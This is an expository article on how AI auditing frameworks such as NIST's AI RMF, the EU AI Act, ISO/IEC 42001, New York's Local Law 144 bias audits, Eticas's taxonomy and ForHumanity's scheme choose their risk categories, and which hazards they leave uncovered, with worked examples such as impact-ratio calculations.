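# Risk categories in AI auditing frameworks and the hazards they leave uncovered

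## AI audits and the job of a risk category

In an AI audit, an auditor examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. Each criterion is a single requirement, and the auditor reports whether it is met. The law requires some audits, while companies seek others to have something to show their customers. Three auditors at a Dutch accountancy firm told Sewandono (2023), for the master's thesis *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, that their clients mostly came to them to manage stakeholders and reputation.

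Most auditing frameworks group their criteria under a few top-level headings, called risk categories, such as ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity. These categories keep a long document readable, but auditors also use them to plan their work, so the choice of categories affects what auditors examine.

### Who takes part

The auditor examines the system and reports on it. The audited organisation, or auditee, built or uses the system and holds nearly all the evidence. The criteria may be written by a legislature, a standards body, a non-profit or the auditing firm itself. The public includes people affected by the system, such as job applicants and patients, as well as the regulators and customers who read the report without seeing the evidence behind it.

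Under the standard definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), an audit must be independent. It is a systematic process of gathering evidence and judging objectively how far that evidence satisfies the audit criteria. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) reproduces this definition in its glossary entry *Audit*. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) sorts audits by who carries them out. An organisation carries out a first-party audit on itself, a customer or another interested outsider carries out a second-party audit, and a certification body or a regulator carries out a third-party audit.

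Under ISO's definition, an assessment that a consultant carries out on an organisation's behalf is still internal. Similarly, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, count an outside contractor's work as self-assessment unless strict safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place. (They have a stake in the matter, since all of them work for BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits.) Internal assessments can check source code, training data and model quality before a product's release, but outsiders do not find them credible, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). An internal risk assessment can end with a ranked list of risks, whereas Lam and colleagues want an external audit to end with an outcome, such as pass or fail, that readers can act on.

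AI auditing has weaker safeguards against lenient audits than financial auditing does. Lam and colleagues write that almost nothing stops an auditor from making its audits easy to pass to win business, or a company from shopping around for the most lenient auditor. Audit methods are also unsettled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it, and found that 65.5% proposed an approach to auditing rather than applying an existing one. Readers can therefore infer little about who did the work, or how, from the label "audit" alone.

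### From category to finding: a hiring tool under "bias"

New York City's Local Law 144, whose final rule took effect in July 2023, requires a bias audit of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Lam and colleagues have published the criteria they use in these audits, so readers can trace how a risk category leads to a finding.

The category is bias. No auditor can check "bias" as such, so the law narrows it to disparate impact: whether the tool favours some racial or ethnic groups, or one sex, over others. From this Lam and colleagues derive criteria, one of which obliges the auditee to disclose an impact ratio for every disfavoured group. The test is a calculation. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates to whom the tool gives a positive outcome, such as a place in the next round, and

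impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most favoured group.

Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 800 women. The rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. When the ratio is below 0.8, the auditee has to justify why the group does worse. In BABL AI's procedure, the auditee calculates and submits these figures, and the auditor verifies them, for instance by watching staff repeat the calculation. Lam and colleagues prefer this to having auditors test the tool directly because they think auditors are poor judges of their own tests, though they acknowledge that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping.

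In the last step, the auditor decides whether the auditee meets the criterion. The auditee has to disclose and justify its ratio, so a company that reports 0.75 with an explanation the auditor accepts can meet the criterion while its tool continues to advance women at three quarters of the rate for men. An employer meets the city's requirements by having had an audit within the past year and publishing a summary of the results, whether or not the tool passes.

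The auditee decides what counts as a positive outcome, such as an interview or a job, and must defend the decision. It may leave a group that makes up less than 2% of the sample out of the ratios if it explains why and reports the group's size and selection rate. Only race or ethnicity and sex are compulsory categories, so a tool that turns away older applicants could still have excellent ratios. The criteria require only that the auditee disclose that age was out of scope.

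### Hazard, harm, mechanism and control

Three complaints that often come up under bias are "discriminatory outcomes", "unrepresentative data" and "no one responsible for checking". These are different kinds of problem. Discriminatory outcomes are a harm, unrepresentative data is a hazard, and the lack of anyone to check is a missing control.

The terms "hazard", "harm" and "risk" come from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and harm as injury to health or damage to property or the environment. This definition of harm suits physical products better than hiring tools, since an applicant wrongly turned down has suffered none of these. AI auditing needs a wider definition, in which harm is damage to people, organisations or society, and a hazard is any condition or event that can lead to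 it. The guide defines risk as a combination of how probable the harm is and how severe it would be.

A mechanism is the concrete way a risk appears in a system. Auditors can test for a mechanism directly, which they can't do with a heading as broad as "bias". Suppose a firm trains its hiring tool on the CVs of past employees, few of whom ever took a career break. The hazard is the lopsided data, the mechanism is that the model learns to mark down CVs with gaps, and the harm is that mothers returning to work lose interviews. A tester can check for this mechanism by submitting pairs of CVs that are identical except for the gap and comparing the scores.

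ERA's *Control* defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, wording it takes from ISO's 2018 risk management guidelines. According to a note to that definition, controls do not always have the effect people intend or assume. Assigning a named manager to review the impact ratios every quarter is a control. Not having this control injures nobody directly, but it allows the hazard to go unnoticed.

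Outcomes, data and responsibility call for different evidence. An auditor learns about outcomes by counting them, about data by examining how it was put together, and about responsibility by reading charters and interviewing staff. Lam and colleagues added a governance section to their New York criteria, although the law does not require one. The auditee must have someone accountable for disparate impact, with defined duties and real influence over changes to the product, and must show that this person carried out those duties before the audit began. These are process criteria, which a company meets by having or doing something, regardless of how the system measures up. A company could satisfy all of them with an impact ratio of 0.5, while a tool with good ratios today may have nobody monitoring it after the next update.

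Frameworks often mix different kinds of risk category, as *PLOT4ai*, a deck of 86 cards describing threats to AI systems, does. According to *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a collection of checklists written from a data protection perspective, PLOT4ai's fairness heading covers discriminatory outcomes and representation bias, while its governance heading covers clarity about roles. An auditor who marks fairness as complete after measuring only outcomes has not checked the data for representation bias.

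### Named, required, tested

Coverage is how far a framework deals with a hazard, and it comes in three degrees. The framework may only name the hazard, a criterion may require someone to act on it, or someone may test the system for it.

*PLOT4ai* lists data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from, among its security threats. Its cards consist of questions and advice, with no pass or fail, so they name data poisoning without requiring anything to be done about it. The New York criteria require more for bias in a hiring tool's training data, because the auditee's risk assessment must identify and evaluate biases at all stages of the system's life. But none of the criteria requires anyone to measure the training data itself. The dataset they cover in detail records how the tool treated candidates and is used to calculate the impact ratios. Differences in selection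 rates between racial groups or between the sexes reach the third degree, since someone has to calculate them from the tool's own results.

Testing for a hazard doesn't necessarily fix it, as the ratio of 0.75 showed. Naming a hazard takes little effort but is still useful. Under ISO/IEC's guide, designers identify each hazard before they estimate and reduce its risk, so a hazard that nobody identifies never reaches the later steps. The guide also defines "safe" as protected from *recognized* hazards, though the word is commonly read as protected from all hazards.

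### The kinds of framework

Most of the risk categories in use come from seven kinds of framework, which differ considerably in whom they bind and what the auditor examines.

- Civil-society certification schemes consist of criteria that a non-profit writes and auditors apply. ForHumanity's, with its five categories of ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity, is one of these.
- Voluntary government frameworks offer advice and bind nobody. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a prominent one, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and is now revising it, in part because the White House told it in July 2025 to take some topics out.
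- Management-system standards concern the way an organisation runs its affairs. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for establishing, maintaining and improving a system for managing AI, as Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* summarises it, so the auditor is mainly examining the organisation and its procedures.
- Laws can make an audit compulsory, as in New York. They can also fix the possible verdicts: under the rules for the EU's Digital Services Act, Lam and colleagues note, an audit ends as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".
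- Commercial auditors' taxonomies are the lists of risks and questions that auditing firms draw up for their own engagements, often by borrowing from the other kinds.
- Security certifications cover the protection of information and computer systems in general, whether or not there is any AI in them. Sewandono compared AI auditing frameworks with four common frameworks and standards for IT audits and found that the AI ones have to cover a broader range of topics.
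- Audits of frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, are the newest kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out how independent outsiders could assess safety and security practices at these companies.

### What the categories decide

Sewandono interviewed three people at one firm, each of whom had worked on roughly three AI audits. They said that the auditor and client first identify the relevant regulations and the industry's risk areas, and agree on themes. The auditors then collect questions on those themes from existing frameworks, ask the client for evidence on each question and combine the findings in a report. The sample is small, but the order of these steps matters because the client helps choose the themes before anyone has seen any evidence.

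A framework's themes largely determine who is on the audit team. Lam and colleagues expect several auditors to divide a bias audit by expertise, with data scientists judging the ratios and people trained in ethics or sociology judging the social aspects. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using subcontractors or consortia when one firm lacks the necessary range of expertise. A framework with no security heading gives an audit firm little reason to bring in a security specialist, and a team without one may not recognize tampered training data.

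Dividing the work by heading also creates gaps between auditors. Lam and colleagues describe a hiring tool that displays candidates over several pages, where recruiters mostly contact those on the first. The auditor reading the risk assessment may come across this, but the auditor checking the impact ratios needs to know it, because a ratio based on who appears anywhere in the results would miss the effect of page order. Lam and colleagues encourage the two auditors to talk to each other, which seems right, though it relies on somebody noticing the issue.

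Risk headings also affect what evidence auditors request. Under bias, the auditor asks for selection rates and demographic records but has no particular reason to ask for a log of who could alter the training data. The evidence can also be skewed toward the model over the full system. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 count in which over 57.3% of the measures proposed for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. Aerospace auditors, by comparison, must test the whole system for system-level faults.

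An audit report leaves out whatever falls outside its chosen themes. To test a method for choosing themes, Sewandono asked 20 people at a camera site of Public Eye, the city of Amsterdam's crowd-monitoring system, to rank seven themes printed on flash cards. The resulting audit questions covered privacy, transparency and fairness, but not technical robustness and safety, which was also among the seven. This is understandable, since people standing in front of a camera have good reason to think first about privacy, and few will wonder whether somebody could tamper with the model. The exercise stopped at the questions because the city wanted some control over which findings became public. If an auditor had gone on to write the report, it would have contained nothing on robustness, and a reader might easily have assumed there were no problems there. Lam and colleagues suggest that audit reports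 state what was out of scope as well as what was in scope.

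## How frameworks choose their categories and justify them

An audit's risk categories affect much of what auditors examine, so it matters how they are chosen. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who all work for the AI auditing firm Eticas, report in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that at least 74 AI risk taxonomies exist, each with its own way of organising risks. Framework writers mostly choose their categories in one of five ways: they start from agreed principles, consult the public, follow a legal mandate, extract risks from existing rules, or build on audits they have carried out. Outside these five, ForHumanity has its own justification for its five categories, researchers at MIT combined dozens of earlier frameworks in one repository, and some auditors of frontier AI companies select risks by what a company can be held to account for.

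A set of risk categories can be bad, for instance because it omits a hazard that later hurts people, even though it can't be true or false in the way a measurement can. Some ways of choosing categories make such an omission much easier to notice than others.

### Agreed principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published principles for AI in 2019. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) lists their five headings: sustainability; human rights, privacy and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability.

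An expert group that the European Commission appointed took a similar path in the same year. It began with the idea that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and turned this into seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

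In 2020 the group published a self-assessment list, ALTAI, with these requirements as its headings. Sewandono counted 135 questions in it.

Some frameworks derive their categories from a set of values, which produces a short list that people with quite different interests can sign. The drawback is that the categories are so broad that hardly any incident could show the list to be incomplete. Suppose somebody corrupts the training data of a medical system, which then recommends the wrong doses. The incident fits under "technical robustness and safety", whether or not any question under that heading would have led an auditor to check the data. It could show that the questions were bad, but not that a category was missing. Broad categories are also of limited use for planning, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues consider the five OECD principles too coarse for it.

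Auditors may also come to treat a broad list as complete. Sewandono's method for choosing audit themes, tested on the city of Amsterdam's crowd-monitoring system, comes from sustainability reporting, where a company must first specify the relevant topics. Sewandono dropped that step because the seven EU requirements were meant to cover everything that trustworthy AI needs. Interviewees in Amsterdam could name their own themes before they saw the seven requirements on cards, but their answers were used only to check how they ranked the cards, so they could not add an eighth theme to the audit.

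### Public consultation

Congress directed NIST in a 2020 act to produce a framework for managing AI risks. NIST issued a request for information, held three workshops, and invited comments on a concept paper and two drafts, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The concept paper came out in December 2021 and the drafts in March and August 2022, and NIST revised the first draft in response to comments at a workshop, according to the law firm Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST released the final version in January 2023.

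NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics that make an AI system trustworthy. The system should be safe, protect people's privacy, and treat them fairly by keeping harmful bias under control. It should also be "explainable and interpretable", "accountable and transparent", "secure and resilient", and "valid and reliable". NIST justifies the list by arguing that neglecting these characteristics can make bad consequences more likely and more severe. It treats validity and reliability as the base for the others. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment, so two auditors could measure the same characteristic differently and both be following the framework. NIST mentions data poisoning under "secure and resilient", in a sentence on common security concerns. It puts tracking where training data came from, which would help an investigator find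 tampering, under "accountable and transparent".

NIST publishes the comments it receives, so anyone can look up who asked for a topic and whether the text includes it. Frameworks that a few experts write in private lack this check. But the check mainly measures support among the people who wrote in, so even a serious hazard could be left out if it worries few of them.

Politics can also change the list. The White House told NIST to take out misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. An auditor cannot tell from this instruction whether those risks have become smaller. The framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, gives no date for the revised version, so the seven characteristics stand for now.

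In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, a companion document with twelve risk areas that are particular to generative AI or that generative AI makes worse:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation (false output that the system presents with confidence)
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenization
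- human-AI configuration, which includes people relying on a system too much
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems that come in with other companies' data, models or software

The seven characteristics are qualities that a system should have, whereas the profile's areas are mostly things that can go wrong, so a critic can more easily point to something missing from the profile. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) notes that the profile has more than two hundred suggested actions. All of them are voluntary. If NIST also applies the White House's instruction to the profile, the areas on environmental impacts and information integrity seem most likely to be affected.

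ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, came out of a narrower consultation, among national standards bodies. It has 38 controls under nine objectives, by Dhiman's count. The headings include policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, data, and information for interested parties. These are parts of a well-run organisation, not risks. A separate annex lists sources of risk, such as model drift (a model getting worse as the world changes) and lack of explainability. The standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts and the law. The certificate concerns how a company manages AI, so harm caused by a certified company's system doesn't show that the certificate was wrong.

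### Legal mandate

The EU AI Act is a law with obligations that depend on what a system is for. Systems for certain purposes, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, count as high-risk, and Articles 9 to 15 set out most of what they must satisfy:

| Article | Subject |
|---|---|
| 9 | Risk-management system |
| 10 | Data and data governance |
| 11 | Technical documentation |
| 12 | Record-keeping |
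| 13 | Transparency to deployers (the organisations that use the system) |
| 14 | Human oversight |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

Most of these are controls. Bias has no article of its own and comes up mainly under Article 10, so an auditor who takes headings from the Act will first encounter it as a question about data. An auditor working under New York's hiring law, by contrast, starts from outcomes. Article 15 does concern how the system behaves, but it requires only "appropriate" levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the Act contains no method for assessing them. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail.

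A company has to obey a law whether or not it agrees with the law's risk categories. Evidence of a gap in those categories therefore matters only once legislators act on it, as they sometimes do. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026, includes new bans aimed at AI-generated child sexual abuse material and at intimate images made without the subject's consent. The bans take effect on 2 December 2026, nearly two and a half years after the EU adopted the AI Act. Dhiman also reports a more basic objection from legal scholars, that the Act classifies a system as high-risk mostly by checking its purpose against a list drawn up beforehand, with little regard to how probable or severe the harm is in practice.

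The same package delayed the high-risk obligations, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Dhiman, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed purposes, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already under EU safety law. A company that commissions an audit of its hiring tool against Articles 9 to 15 today is therefore preparing early.

A regulator's own toolkit has a narrower scope, set by the regulator's powers. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, so a model trained only on sensor readings to predict when a turbine will fail raises few of the issues in its AI risk toolkit, even if somebody has tampered with the readings. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises banks, and its framework for examiners (OCC, 2026) has sixteen components. These include third-party and vendor risk, operational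 resilience and cybersecurity, but bias has no heading of its own. (The document is about "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term for AI, as *AI by any other name?* by Dickey explains.) Regulators can reasonably leave out what lies beyond their powers, but a company that borrows such a toolkit as a general checklist may wrongly assume that it covers everything.

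### Extraction from existing rules

In 2024 Zeng and colleagues built a taxonomy, AIR 2024, from existing rules. According to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, it contains 314 types of risk, extracted from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies and arranged in four levels. Of the five approaches, this one is the easiest to trace, because a reader can check any entry against the 24 documents and could also show that the researchers had overlooked something in them.

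However, the check covers only what is in the documents, so it misses hazards that no regulator or company had written about and rules written after 2024. Agreement among the documents is also weaker evidence than it looks, since regulators and companies read one another's rules. Company policies often focus on what customers may not do with a model, so I expect hazards from a developer's own practices to get less attention.

 

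Galdon Clavell and colleagues also criticize the list's length, because auditors who work with 314 types have to spend time deciding which type each finding belongs to. They credit it with going further than most catalogues because it comes with AIR-Bench, a set of tests for models. Those tests examine only the model, so they would miss problems in the system around it, such as the order in which a hiring tool displays candidates.

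### Audit practice

Eticas built its taxonomy from its own audits of more than fifty AI systems in twelve sectors. Seven of its ten categories are familiar: bias, privacy, security, transparency, reliability, governance and environmental impact. The other three are agentic AI, for systems that plan and act with little human involvement; organisational readiness, for the skills and leadership a company needs to use AI well; and autonomy and agency, for problems such as people relying on AI too much. The taxonomy divides these categories into 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories.

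Galdon Clavell and colleagues base their subcategories on how risks are tested. They split a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two risks if auditors would always test them together. They apply similar reasoning to the sub-groups. Bias and fairness has three because unequal outcomes call for statistics, demeaning portrayals for content analysis, and bias that builds up over time for long-term monitoring.

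This rule makes it possible to say that a category is wrong, which is rare. If an auditor needs two methods for one subcategory, the subcategory is a mistake. By that standard, one of Eticas's own entries looks doubtful. Eticas treats the leakage of sensitive information as a single subcategory, but it uses different probes, data and thresholds to test whether a model reveals what a user has just typed in and whether it recites personal data from its training. Galdon Clavell and colleagues treat these as two mechanisms of one risk. That is defensible, but it means the rule leaves room for judgment about where one method ends and another begins.

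Eticas acknowledges that its structure does not divide up the risks neutrally, calling it "a residue of practice". The most developed parts cover what Eticas repeatedly had to test in clients' systems. A hazard that clients seldom pay anyone to examine will therefore get little coverage, however dangerous it is. The framework names data poisoning under security and misuse, but Eticas has so far run its full procedure, from test to grade, only on examples from privacy and from bias and fairness.

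Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their taxonomy with the twelve areas of NIST's Generative AI Profile to look for gaps. They found that it covered seven areas directly and four in part, but lacked intellectual property. They chose not to add a category because an audit of a system can't measure copyright and patent questions, and they advise users to get a supplementary framework instead. Comparison with an outside list can reveal omissions that the firm's own experience would not, although it can't reveal a hazard missing from both lists.

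### Four ways of organising the categories

Two groups could agree on the full list of hazards and still sort them under different headings. Galdon Clavell and colleagues mapped their taxonomy to 18 frameworks and distinguished four ways of arranging hazards. Besides the frameworks above, their examples include IBM's AI Risk Atlas and the AI safety framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee.

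| Organised by | Example | Top-level headings |
|---|---|---|
| Domain of harm | NIST's Generative AI Profile | Data privacy, environmental impacts, information security and nine others |
| Lifecycle stage | IBM's AI Risk Atlas | Input, inference, output, non-technical, agentic |
| Source of risk | TC260's framework | Endogenous, application, derivative |
| Principle | OECD principles | Sustainability, accountability and three others |

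Each way of arranging categories obscures something. Organising them by domain of harm, for example, makes it hard to see that one cause can produce several kinds of harm. Suppose an attacker inserts false records into a hiring tool's training data so that it marks women down. The auditor responsible for bias sees a poor impact ratio and may attribute it to ordinary skewed data, while tampering is left to a colleague working on security.

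Organising by lifecycle stage puts the false records under the input stage, where somebody could catch them. But the women lose their interviews at the output stage, and a report in this order has no single place where readers can find out who gets hurt. Lifecycle headings suit developers, who work in stages, better than regulators, who mostly think in terms of harms. Some of these headings, such as IBM's "non-technical", aren't stages.

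TC260's headings separate risks within the technology from risks in its use and from wider knock-on effects. This helps in deciding who should fix a problem, but it also splits a single harm across headings. Women might lose interviews because of corrupted data or because recruiters misuse a sound tool, and nobody counts these cases together. Galdon Clavell and colleagues could match their taxonomy to this framework only at the level of whole categories.

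Categories based on principles don't show how a harm comes about, and giving each principle its own heading makes conflicts between them easy to overlook. NIST warns that when data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, with consequences for fairness. An auditor who reports on privacy and fairness in separate chapters could miss that a privacy improvement caused a fairness problem.

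Some frameworks fit none of the four arrangements well. Galdon Clavell and colleagues put the four functions of NIST's framework (govern, map, measure and manage) under lifecycle stage, but governing applies at every stage. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 are organised by duty, so readers have to work out which hazard each duty addresses.

Combining ways of organising categories can help. Eticas organises by harm and also tags each subcategory with a lifecycle stage, so an auditor can find everything to check before a system is released. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with comments open until 18 December. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This places data poisoning much more precisely than "secure and resilient"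 does, though the taxonomy covers only attacks and ways to mitigate them.

### The questions in fourteen audit frameworks

A framework's headings show only part of its priorities, and counting the questions under them can suggest different ones. For the Delft thesis, Sewandono searched some 2,000 documents, found fourteen AI auditing frameworks, split them into 595 questions and gave each question one or more of 23 labels, such as fairness, security and documentation. Six frameworks came from academics, six from auditing or regulatory bodies, and two from AI developers, Google and OpenAI.

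A framework's length and focus seem to depend heavily on who wrote it. Frameworks from auditors and regulators averaged 75 questions, compared with 19 for those from academics and 16 for those from developers. Academics tended to concentrate on their own fields. For example, a framework on environmental and social reporting had many questions about environmental impact, which most of the others barely covered. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which follows paper trails through government, emphasised documentation. Sewandono developed these explanations after seeing the counts, and two developers are too few to generalise from, but the pattern is what one would expect if people write about the risks they know.

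A framework's questions can differ greatly from its headings. Security, privacy and fairness are among the seven characteristics in NIST's framework, but each label applied to only about one of the 72 items (1%) that Sewandono took from it, while documentation accounted for 47%. In other frameworks, security's share ranged from 18% of the questions in the Court of Audit's framework to none of the 14 in an early one from ISACA, an international association of IT auditors.

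Sewandono then merged the fourteen frameworks into one under the seven EU requirements, following an auditor's suggestion. Technical robustness and safety ended up with 80 questions, and societal and environmental well-being with 13. Sewandono says this is partly because technical questions, such as whether anyone has validated the labels on the training data, are easier to make concrete, and partly because many of the original frameworks had a technical or IT audit background. The number of questions under a heading is therefore a poor guide to how serious its risks are.

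The four IT audit frameworks that Sewandono compared with the AI ones have narrower aims. COBIT is about aligning IT with business goals, ITIL about services that meet customers' needs, ISO 27001 about information security, and ISAE 3402 about controls at outside service providers that affect a client's financial reporting. Sewandono finds that these frameworks focus on risk management, security, performance and value to the business. They do not include fairness, safety, environmental impact or explainability. The AI frameworks add these because AI systems can be unpredictable and opaque, and because they affect people outside the company that runs them.

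AI auditing frameworks cover many more topics than ISO 27001, which is devoted to security. On average, security accounts for 9% of the questions in frameworks from auditors and regulators, 6% in those from developers and 5% in those from academics. An auditor who works only from an AI framework could easily examine a company's security less thoroughly than one doing an ordinary ISO 27001 audit.

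## ForHumanity's five categories and what their criteria require

ForHumanity, a non-profit that Ryan Carrier founded in 2016, sorts AI risk into ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity. Its certification scheme, Independent Audit of AI Systems, is modeled on financial auditing. ForHumanity writes the criteria, trains individual auditors and licenses the firms that employ them, and those firms decide whether a company's system complies. Under the *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5*, its 2023 handbook for these firms, a firm may not audit a company it helped prepare and is liable if it falsely certifies compliance. These rules make lenient audits riskier for the auditor, though the company still defines what the audit covers in its contract with the firm.

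ForHumanity wants governments to approve its criteria and make the audits mandatory. Where governments aren't ready, it tries to get companies to adopt the criteria anyway, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions* (2026), a January draft for tools that help employers hire and manage staff.

### How ForHumanity justifies the five

ForHumanity sent NIST a submission in 2021, when NIST was gathering comments for its AI framework. In that submission, *Comments of ForHumanity In the Matter of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues (2021) write that ForHumanity has "identified" five key areas of risk to humans. Where they introduce the five, they don't describe any survey of incidents or comparison of frameworks behind the choice. Later they write that the audit classifies *all* AI risk into these five categories,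 which it then breaks down into thousands of criteria. ForHumanity's web page *FH Risk Management Framework* similarly describes the five as covering the range of negative impacts.

The claim to cover everything is hard to test because the five categories have loose boundaries. In an interview from around 2020 with Brunner, who runs the Swiss foundation CognitiveValley, Carrier said that the categories overlap and that ForHumanity's community of contributors would define the boundaries. Showing that the categories leave something out is therefore as hard as it is with the EU's seven broad requirements.

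ForHumanity's *FH Risk Management Process* gives a better argument for the five categories, which it presents as reflecting harm to people, regardless of how a company divides up its departments. Carrier and colleagues complain that most organisations split AI risk among functions such as quality, safety and data protection, so the board never gets a coherent picture. That criticism seems fair, although two of the five categories, cybersecurity and privacy, are also departments in many companies.

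ForHumanity doesn't always use the five categories itself. Its *FH AI Risk Taxonomy v2.1* (2022) has thirteen top-level categories, which include safety, explainability, accessibility and sustainability but not trust. Its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0*, published in 2026 for organisations that buy AI, algorithmic and autonomous (AAA) systems, lists the five in its introduction but groups its criteria under 33 other headings. Some of these headings, such as bias mitigation, correspond to one of the five, but an auditor interested in trust would have to look under several, including explainability, control and human oversight.

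### Ethics

The ethics criteria mainly require a company to have certain people and procedures in place. It must have an ethics committee whose members are trained to recognise "ethical choices", the points at which building or using an AI system calls for moral judgment. According to the ForHumanity guidance, the committee writes the company's code of ethics, takes responsibility for these choices and records them in an ethical risk assessment, which the company publishes. Carrier and colleagues also want companies to disclose how they interpret "soft law", or guidance without legal force.

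A committee is meant to take ethical choices away from the team building the system, which has an interest in shipping it. ForHumanity adds in its manual that committees bring in more points of view and keep their knowledge when a member leaves, but concedes that one forceful person can dominate them. If a committee is impractical, a company can give the job to a single officer who reports directly to top management. The certification report should then note that this arrangement is riskier.

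These requirements don't specify what the committee should decide. ForHumanity defers to local law and to the company's own code. This deference extends even to gender equality. According to the manual, ForHumanity upholds the principle but will leave it out of the criteria for a country that doesn't. Two companies could make opposite decisions about the same system and both comply, as long as each followed and documented the required process.

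ForHumanity sets some limits in its procurement guidance. The ethics committee must check proposals for prohibited techniques, such as deceptive designs that harm users. ForHumanity also prohibits systems without a validated hypothesis about why their inputs should cause the results they predict. A vendor whose tool scores job applicants on their facial expressions might struggle to provide such a hypothesis.

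### Bias

In their bias criteria, Carrier and colleagues want companies to reduce bias in the data, the variables that record protected characteristics such as race, the model's other inputs and settings, and the outputs. The data problems they list include bad labels, unrepresentative samples and the assumptions of the people who built the dataset. They also list barriers that keep some people out of the data, as when a company collects it through an app that blind people can't use.

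In the 2026 guidance, ForHumanity tells buyers to set thresholds for judging whether a vendor has done enough to address bias, including testing whether its data are representative. The vendor should compare the data with at least two benchmarks: the general population and the people on whom the system will be used. The criteria for New York's hiring law require less than this.

Buyers also have to look at adverse impact in the system's outcomes. The company's own ethics committee sets the threshold, and ForHumanity gives 70%, 80% and 90% as examples. These figures probably refer to the impact ratio, in which case a hiring tool with a ratio of 0.75 would pass at a company that chose 70% but be flagged at one that chose 80%.

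Local law determines which groups count as protected. ForHumanity gives the example of socioeconomic status, which it says is a protected characteristic in Scotland but not under US law. The same tool could therefore need an extra analysis in Scotland.

### Privacy

Most of the privacy criteria come from data-protection law. By 2021 ForHumanity had submitted a certification scheme based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. Before such an audit, a company typically draws a diagram of where personal data enter and leave the system, states its legal basis for using them and specifies where the processing happens. Under the UK scheme, if another company processes data on the audited company's behalf and supplies the AI component, that component needs a separate certificate.

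One privacy requirement is a "necessity assessment", in which the company has to determine whether each item of personal data is vital and whether an AI system is the only or best solution.

This category largely does not apply to systems that use no personal data. Under ForHumanity's procurement guidance, the buyer's experts first decide whether the system needs personal data, and the vendor must provide a data protection impact assessment only if it does. This follows the law closely, but it means the category does not cover a model that leaks a client's trade secrets, which presumably falls under cybersecurity.

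### Trust

Trust is the broadest of the five categories and the least like a risk. Carrier and colleagues refer to eight ways of building it, including transparency, accountability, disclosure and explainability, "but also control and safety". Carrier gave Brunner a shorter list of the hallmarks of trust: accessibility, explainability, control and safety.

For explainability, the ForHumanity guidance calls for a plain-language statement of how the system works, what it is optimised for, where it gets its data and how people can challenge a decision. Vendors may also offer a process called Explainability+, which helps people understand how they could have got a better result. For example, a rejected applicant might learn that the tool gave no credit for an expired certificate.

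The control criteria are more concrete. An authorised person must be able to stop the system, which must then stay off until a human restarts it. People must also be able to return it to its last known good state and prevent it from copying its own source code, and the system must not be able to override these controls. A tester could check much of this directly by trying to stop the system.

Carrier and colleagues describe safety as including enough testing to establish validity and reliability. Validity means that the results measure what they are supposed to measure, and reliability means that the system performs its specified functions under specified conditions. The company also needs performance indicators to check that the system keeps to its intended purpose. These checks depend on how well the company has specified the conditions and the purpose. A chatbot could be reliable in every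 situation its developer considered and still be dangerous in a situation nobody anticipated.

### Cybersecurity

In 2021 Carrier and colleagues wrote that passing the audit requires complying with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which covers organisational security in general. ForHumanity has since written its own cybersecurity criteria. According to ForHumanity's *Cybersecurity*, AI has brought new kinds of attack that the old frameworks do not comprehensively address, and the new criteria fill this gap while still meeting all NIST and ISO requirements.

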